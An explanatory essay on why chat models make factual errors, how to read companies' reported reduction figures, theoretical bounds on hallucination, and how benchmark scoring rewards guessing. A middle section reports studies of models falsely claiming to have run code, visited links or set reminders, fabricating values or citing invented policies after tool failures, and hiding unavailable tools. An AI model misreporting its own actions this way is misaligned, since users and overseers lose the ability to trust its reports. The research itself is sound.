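# Factual errors in chat models: why they are hard to reduce, and how far to trust the figures companies report

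## What counts as a factual error, and what it means to reduce it

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers written questions in ordinary language. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and some of what they present as fact is false. Researchers and companies usually call such a false statement a "hallucination"; a plainer term is "factual error". Errors are harder to spot in long answers, because a reply of several paragraphs can make dozens of separate statements, and a wrong dose or date looks just like the rest. The companies that build chat models now publish figures for how often their models make factual errors and how much that rate has fallen.

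On May 5, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for all ChatGPT users. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that in internal tests the model made "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. To interpret these figures, a reader would need to know what OpenAI counted as a false claim, whether the percentages refer to the number of false claims or to their share of all claims, how many claims each model made in total, how often each declined to answer, and whether the models could search the web.

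### How a chat model comes to its answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language. Afterwards, it can continue a passage on almost any subject, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

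Post-training turns a language model into a chat model. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on rewards. In reinforcement learning, the method that uses rewards, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI uses this method to teach some models to reason before they reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document the company published with the model to report its tests and known risks, these models can produce a long internal chain of thought and learn to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes.

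A model's knowledge from training stops at some date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for a release on September 1. Web search fills part of the gap. The software around the model runs a query and adds text from the results to the model's input before it writes its answer. This can supply facts missing from training, but it also adds new sources of error, because the page may be wrong or the model may misread it. GPT-5.5 Instant decides when to search, and OpenAI lists better decisions about this among the model's improvements. When browsing is on, a lower error rate may therefore be due partly to better searching as well as to a better model.

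### Three kinds of falsehood

The most familiar kind of factual error is a false statement about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a model with training data up to September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, although the Paris games have already taken place.

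Bang and colleagues nevertheless do not call the Tokyo answer a hallucination, because it matches the training data. They reserve that word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text in the model's input. They define it this way partly because judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and even controversial, whereas judging consistency requires only the material the model had. They also do so because the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but that adds nothing to its knowledge, while access to up-to-date documents can let it get the Olympics right.

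The second reason is a good one for anyone trying to fix a model, but the first is harder to act on because outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data. Bang and colleagues build test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In any case, the outdated answer misleads a user who relies on it. OpenAI defines hallucinations more broadly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models," and the Tokyo answer fits that definition. The choice of definition matters when comparing two published rates because it directly shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes.

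A model can also be unfaithful to a document that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, which a model summarizes as saying that the agency rejected the vaccine. That summary is both unfaithful and false, but an answer can have only one of these faults. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The Olympics did take place in Paris, but the answer is unfaithful to the document. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is faithful but repeats the mistake. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses the terms "factuality" and "faithfulness" for this distinction.

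False reports by a model about its own actions or abilities are a separate category. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real conversations, describes models that presented invented output as the result of running code, claimed to have visited a link, or confirmed that they had set a reminder, though they were not equipped to do any of these things. Some users objected, but in other conversations the user didn't comment on the claims.

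Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested one version of this on 1,024 items. They had the model call a software tool and ensured that the result was unusable. With instructions like those of a deployed product, 14.1% of responses either asserted a value that the tool's output could not support or declined while citing an invented policy or limit. No response did either when the tool reported an error outright, but up to 45.3% did when it reported success and returned a redacted, corrupted or otherwise useless value. The large difference between these conditions depended on how the tool labeled its failure, which is hard to explain as a gap in the model's knowledge of the world.

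OpenAI and Anthropic both measure such false reports separately from factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts factual errors under "Hallucinations" and false reports of completed actions, tool access or verification under a heading about deception. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

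A model can improve on one kind of error without improving on another. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But on closed-book factual questions, which the model answers from memory, it gave more incorrect answers than Claude Mythos 5. It also gave more correct ones, because it declined to answer less often. Different kinds of error also take different evidence to catch. Anyone can look up the date of an Olympics on the web, but checking whether a model ran the code it claims to have run requires a record of its actions.

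### The units of measurement

Suppose a user asks for the history of a small lighthouse, and the answer makes ten statements. Eight are true, but the builder's name and the year the lamp went electric are false. The basic terms used in this subject apply to this answer as follows.

- A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader could check on its own. "The lighthouse opened in 1871" is a claim; "it is well worth a visit" is not.
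- The claim-level error rate is the share of all checked claims that are false: two in ten, or 20%.
- The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. The lighthouse answer counts as one flawed answer, as it would with nine false claims. Some reports count only major errors.
- Abstention means declining to give a specific answer, as in "I don't know who built it."
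- Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. If a model attaches "90% sure" to a hundred claims, about ninety of them should be true.
- A relative reduction is the fall in a rate as a share of the old rate. A fall from 20% to 10% is a 50% relative reduction, and so is a fall from 2% to 1%.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it is wrong half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, and a user can use that information. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can simply report that, while a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

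Readers need the starting rate to interpret a relative reduction. A 52.5% reduction could take the share of claims that are wrong from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%, and a user would experience these very differently. The rates in such tests also don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that it chose prompts on which the model is most likely to err, and that the resulting rates do not reflect how common errors are in everyday ChatGPT conversations.

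### Four meanings of "fewer errors"

Now suppose the user asks about ten lighthouses, and each answer contains ten claims, two of them false. The developer then releases a new model and announces that errors have fallen by half. At least four different changes would support the announcement.

| What changed | Claims made | False claims | True claims | Claim-level error rate | Questions that got a flawed answer |
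| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (old model) | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 10 of 10 |
| One false claim in each answer becomes true | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10 of 10 |
| Each answer is half as long | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 10 of 10 |
| The same number of errors falls in half as many answers | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 5 of 10 |
| The model declines half the questions | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 5 of 10 |

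The user learns more true things than before only in the second row. In the third and fifth rows, the numbers of true and false claims both halve, so any given claim is as likely to be false as before. In the fourth row, the number of false claims is the same as for the old model, but the number of flawed answers halves.

Real results mix these effects. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* includes GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and gpt-5-main, one of the GPT-5 models. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, a relative reduction of 26%. The share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, or by 44%. The number of correct claims per answer also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. If the claim-level rate pools the claims from all answers, these numbers imply that false claims per answer fell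 from about 1.0 to 0.63, or by 38%. OpenAI could fairly have announced 26%, 38% or 44% fewer errors, depending on which measure it used.

Longer answers pull the two rates apart in the other direction. On conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. The company's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, so each response has more chances to include a false one. (Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" is possible only if at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%.)

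Error rates can fall most when a model declines to answer more questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI compared its older model o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The error rate fell from 75% to 26%, a relative reduction of 65%, while the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 24% to 22%. The biggest change was in the share of questions the model declined to answer, which rose from 1% to 52%. Among the questions each model did answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 76% to 54%, a real but much smaller improvement. For someone who cannot check the answers, a model that says "I don't know" is still far better than one that guesses and is usually wrong.

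The wording of the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement suggests that its figure is a count of false claims, which shorter answers would lower without any gain in accuracy. Nicolas (2026), in *ChatGPT*, a news report on the German site ifun.de, writes that, according to OpenAI, the new model needs about 30% fewer words than its predecessor. If the number of claims fell in the same proportion, a 52.5% drop in the count would mean a drop of only about 32% in the claim-level rate.

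Two details in the system card count against this reading. The factuality results are given as shares of claims and of responses, with no raw counts. And on HealthBench Professional, a test of questions from clinicians' work, the new model's answers averaged 2,775 characters, up from 2,285 for the old model. The 52.5% is therefore more likely a fall in the claim-level rate. But that rate can also fall if the model leaves out the details it was most likely to get wrong.

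## Why learning from text leaves errors behind

Some of a model's factual errors repeat errors in its training text. But even a model trained only on true text would make factual errors, according to *Why language models hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. The argument concerns base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

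### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with labeling a given text valid or invalid, a task they call "Is-It-Valid". Half the texts in the labeling test are valid, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can do the labeling task, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above a threshold, and invalid otherwise. If true and false statements get similar probabilities, the model will mislabel many of them, and it will also generate many of the false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the model's error rate:

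err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model labels wrongly.
- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, the threshold in the labeling task. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives these texts and their actual share of the training distribution.

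The proof covers the two ways a model can mislabel a text. The model may label an error as valid because it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model generates this error at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The model may also label a valid text as an error because it gives that text a probability of 1/|E| or less. If such texts make up 20% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also puts 20% of its own probability on texts at or below that threshold. The valid texts among them can take up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability, which is very little, so nearly all of the 20% goes to errors.

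Suppose the training distribution consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200, so it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all their possible birthdays. Each of these statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels the 200 unknown true statements as errors, which is 10% of the test. The bound gives 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 of its guesses about the unknown birthdays is right.

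Now suppose that the model outputs "I don't know" whenever it would have guessed. Its error rate falls to zero, but δ rises from zero to 20%, because the model now puts all of its probability on texts above the threshold, and those texts make up only 80% of the training distribution. So the bound allows a model without errors, but implies that such a model must be miscalibrated in this sense.

Pretraining discourages that kind of miscalibration. Its objective, cross-entropy loss, penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs, and the abstaining model gives no probability to 200 true statements. Kalai and colleagues also argue more generally that if δ is not zero, the loss can be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some factor close to one, then rescaling so that the total is still one. Training has therefore not yet reached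 a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should end up with a small δ.

Calibration here means that the model's output matches the distribution of text, whereas the word usually means reporting confidence accurately. A chat model that declines to guess birthdays doesn't match that distribution, but it can still report its confidence with perfect accuracy.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The bound already covers this case, because V can include abstentions. A calibrated model would abstain about as often as the text does, but it would still guess where the text gives a specific answer that the model has not learned.

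### Facts that appear only once

The birthday example assumes that the model has no information about 20% of the birthdays. Nobody can count the facts missing from real text, but Good-Turing estimation can approximate their share. The method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It uses the fraction of examples so far that have appeared exactly once to estimate the probability that the next example will be something new.

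We can see why this works by removing one birthday mention at random from a large collection. The rest of the collection lacks that birthday only if it appeared exactly once. The chance that the removed mention is new to the rest is therefore the fraction of mentions whose birthday appears only once. The next mention should have about the same chance of being new.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first applied this estimate to language models. It considers "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that writes whole sentences this way will mostly make things up. If half of all posts about such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of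 the ones it generates.

That earlier result did not cover questions from a user or answers like "I don't know". The 2025 paper covers both. It defines the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that get a specific answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

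where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. For birthdays, m is 364.

Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure omits the smaller terms in their formula. When these are included, the minimum error rate for a calibrated model is 18.9% for a billion training examples, but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can come close to the minimum, with an error rate of at most 20.0% for a billion examples. So for facts of this kind, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

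The 20% is an illustration, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure it in real training data. It is also a share of mentions, not people. Suppose a text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and four celebrities' birthdays 20 times each. Then 83% of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20 out of 100 mentions, or 20%. The predicted error rate applies if users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them, and the actual rate will be higher if they ask more about obscure people. The model may still get the once-mentioned birthdays right, since it may have memorized all of them. The singleton rate matters because it indicates how many birthdays the model has not seen at all.

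A base model's guesses can carry over into the finished product. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chat model, was asked for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, called bigram models, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

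The trend supports the theory, although the slope is only half of what the singleton rate alone would predict. Miscalibration, which lowers the bound, rose along with the singleton rate. When Miao and Kearns increased miscalibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, the error rate fell by up to 40% while the singleton rate stayed the same.

A bigram model is a poor stand-in for a modern chat model, though. It chooses each item by looking only at the one before it, so it can easily attach the director of one film to the cast of another. Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer memory made fewer errors. They also fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind chat models, on short biographies and found the same direction of effect. (The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which are Kalai's and Vempala's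 initials and affiliations.)

### Errors on facts that appear many times

The singleton rate does not explain one of the best-known kinds of error, the invented reference. Books and articles appear in many places, such as their writers' web pages, publication indexes and other articles. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them, yet chat models do. When the OpenAI team asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three got the title and year wrong, and two also named the wrong university.

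Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors could come from a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent a pattern or has not fitted it well. Their simplest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...", because both prompts end with the same two words. If the prompts are equally common and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", the model's error rate is at least 50%, however much text it is trained on.

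Modern models have limits of this kind too. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as a few chunks, or tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. OpenAI's 2025 paper concludes that the likely cause of the errors was the model rather than a lack of information in the training data.

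The same paper briefly covers three other causes:

- **Computational difficulty.** If a question asks for the decryption of a securely encrypted message, the answer exists, but no feasible computation will find it. A model that gives a specific answer will almost certainly be wrong.
- **Unfamiliar questions.** A model may have seen the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead in one form and fail on a variation that is rare in its training text.
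- **False training data.** Base models can repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the text they learned from. The bounds assume that the training text contains no errors, so with real text one would expect higher error rates. Post-training reduces some errors of this kind.

### Too many facts for the available memory

A more recent theory, from *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026), deals directly with facts that a model has seen but cannot recall. It treats the model as a memory of limited size. When the model has to store more facts than will fit, it can only store them approximately, and some of its answers will be wrong. In information theory, this trade-off between storage and accuracy is called "rate-distortion" and has an exact formula.

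In their setting there are N possible questions, each with one of K possible answers, and the correct answers are random. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, stores what it has learned in B bits, and then has to answer a question picked at random from all N. Its error rate is at least

(M/N) × D*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second part covers questions whose answers the learner never saw, where it can only guess. The first part covers questions whose answers it did see. D*(B/M) is the lowest possible share of wrong answers when the learner has B/M bits for each fact. To find it, one solves the following equation for D, where r is the number of bits per fact:

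r = log₂K + D log₂D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) − D log₂(K − 1)

If each fact has ten possible answers, storing it perfectly takes log₂10, or about 3.32, bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 facts. A learner that tries to store 50 facts in 160 bits must get at least 1.1% of them wrong. With 500 facts, the minimum is 65.3%, compared with 90% for pure guessing.

More training data can still reduce a model's overall error rate. In the same example, the minimum error rate across all 5,000 possible questions falls slightly, from 89.1% to 87.5%, when the learner is given 500 facts instead of 50. It recalls each fact less reliably but has some information about more of them. A learner could also store a few facts perfectly and ignore the rest.

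Several of the assumptions favor the learner. For instance, it does not have to use any memory to store which questions it has seen. But one assumption, that facts are random, is unrealistic and works strongly against it. A model that has learned a company's founding date, for example, can work out the company's age in any year. Wang and colleagues extend the theory to such cases, where each stored fact answers several questions, so the same amount of memory can answer more of them.

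They also experimented on existing language models. They invented random names, assigned each a digit from 0 to 9, and trained the models to recall the digits. To vary the available memory, they used LoRA adapters, small sets of additional parameters that are trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. An adapter's rank determines its size. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the wrong digit for a name it had trained on.

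| Facts in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

More facts led to more errors, and larger adapters delayed the increase. Paraphrasing the questions also raised the error rate of another model, DeepSeek's with 32 billion parameters, from 3.5% to 15.2% on 512 facts. Wang and colleagues measured an error rate of 9.1% on 8,192 questions when about ten questions depended on each fact, compared with 44.7% when every question had its own independent answer.

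The experiment shows that a model can fail on facts it has trained on, but it is weak evidence that the theoretical limit caused the failures. Storing 8,192 random digits takes about 27,000 bits, and by a rough count even the smallest adapter has about three million adjustable parameters. It seems more likely that training failed to use the available capacity than that the capacity ran out. Wang and colleagues do not equate an adapter's rank with the number of bits in the theory, and they note that the training procedure can affect how many facts a model stores.

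### Whether factual errors are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucinations if people use it as a general problem solver. In their formal setting, a hallucination is any difference between the model's output and that of a function that gives the correct output for every input. They use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every computable function. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, this holds for any architecture, training data or prompting technique.

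The proof relies on a technique called diagonalization. It numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another impossibility result, in which Banerjee and colleagues linked detecting a model's hallucinations to the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for any given computer program, whether it will ever stop running, and no program can solve it in every case.

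These proofs do not establish how often a model will be wrong. The diagonal argument defines the correct answers only so that each model on the list gets something wrong, and the questions need not resemble any that a person would ask. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still have an error rate close to zero if those questions almost never come up. One response, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), makes this point in its title.

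*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract setting in which an algorithm sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can succeed with only finitely many errors. But an algorithm can succeed if it is allowed infinitely many errors, even if they must become so rare that their long-run rate is zero.

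OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Its 2025 paper describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This is compatible with the result of Xu and colleagues because they define hallucination differently. They count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else, while OpenAI does not count it as an error because it is not a false statement.

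I think OpenAI's definition is more useful to someone who relies on a chat model's answers, but the reply doesn't show that errors can be avoided without significant drawbacks.

In the example from Wang and colleagues, a learner with 160 bits could answer the 48 questions it has stored perfectly and decline the other 4,952. It would make no errors but would answer fewer than 1% of the questions. Other theoretical work that OpenAI's paper cites finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

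The bounds on base models do not set a minimum error rate for ChatGPT or any other finished product. Post-training changes the distribution of a model's answers, so δ may no longer be small. OpenAI found that GPT-4, an earlier model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Web search also helps by supplying facts from outside the model, though it helps less with mistakes like miscounting letters.

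The bounds also give little information about long answers, because OpenAI's paper counts a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error. This corresponds to a response-level error rate, and the theory has no equivalent of the claim-level rate.

### How a model registers that it knows a name

A model needs some internal signal of whether it has the answer in order to abstain at the right moments. Kalai and Vempala point to several studies that detect false statements from a model's internal state, from the probabilities it gives to words, or from its answers to follow-up questions. They consider these findings compatible with their theory, because a model trained only to predict text should produce plausible falsehoods even if it has the information to recognize them.

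Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal inside Google's Gemma models that indicates whether the model knows about a person or thing. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into simpler components. Some components were active for names of people, films, cities or songs the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. By changing the activity of these components, the researchers could make the chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. They had found the components in the base model, which suggests that the signal develops in pretraining and that post-training then uses it.

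Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Components that lead the model to decline are active by default, and a familiar name activates other components that suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers artificially activated the components for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

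The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The Anthropic researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. This is one example from one small model, and the explanation is partly a hypothesis. If it holds more widely, users should be especially careful with questions about obscure details of well-known people, because a familiar name may lead the model to answer even when it cannot recall those details.

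## Why later training and scoring reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it can't recall a fact. But developers mostly judge their models with tests that give no credit for that answer, so a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

### Why a guess costs nothing

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

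- expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- expected score for abstaining = 0

Guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. OpenAI notes that over thousands of questions, such guesses raise a model's score above that of a more careful model.

With web search, a model is unsure about fewer questions, but when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

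The proof is about scores, which affect a model indirectly, when developers use test results to choose training data, methods and the model they release. Reinforcement learning can also use the same right-or-wrong scoring as its reward. *KARL* (2026), a study of how to train models to abstain, found that such rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

### How the major benchmarks score "I don't know"

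Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine mark answers, or parts of answers, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine are GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (multiple choice), Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH (mathematics), BBH (mostly reasoning puzzles), IFEval (following instructions), SWE-bench (fixing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

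The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real user conversations on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some problems, such as factual errors, gets 5 or 6. An answer of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false one.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but a model could score perfectly on that measure by answering every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence.

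Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and there are exceptions outside it. One of the four leaderboards belongs to HELM, a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which accept "unknown" as an answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the independent benchmark AA-Omniscience also penalizes wrong answers.

### A penalty tied to the required confidence

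Some school exams have long discouraged guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. OpenAI's 2025 paper proposes doing the same for language models, with a penalty that depends on how confident the model should be before it answers. If that threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

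p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 60% sure of its answer, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint. The table shows the expected score for answering at several thresholds.

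| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The same rule appears in other forms, and the model should make the same decisions under each. Kalai and colleagues give t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales the points down, so that at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

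The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores better when the penalty is low, and a more cautious model scores better when it is high. If the penalty is stated, one model can get the best score at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers. OpenAI's paper calls this ability "behavioral calibration". A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across penalty levels, without asking the model how confident it is.

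All of this assumes the model has a usable estimate of p. A penalty encourages the model to use such an estimate but does not provide one.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA results from the first section show how much the scoring rule matters. The last three rows of this table show the published results rescored with different penalties. A model that always abstained would score 0.

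| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher than the newer one only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. If the penalty is 1 point, even the newer model would score higher by always abstaining, because only 46% of the answers it gives are right.

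Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. Without special instructions, it was right on 16.0% of questions and wrong on 20.8%. When they told it never to abstain, it was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%, almost the same as o4-mini's 20.2% and 79.3%. So the newer model's low error rate came almost entirely from declining to answer, and it could answer only slightly more questions correctly than the older one.

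They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table shows the results with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
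| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score once the penalty is applied. The penalty itself is enough to cause this reversal, since the check also helped when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model did take the stakes into account to some extent. The models still didn't adjust enough at stated penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check.

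### What human ratings reward

Many requests have no answer key, so developers also train models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A rater who cannot check a fact may well prefer a confident, complete answer to one with gaps. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty or give little information, and often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate but hedged one.

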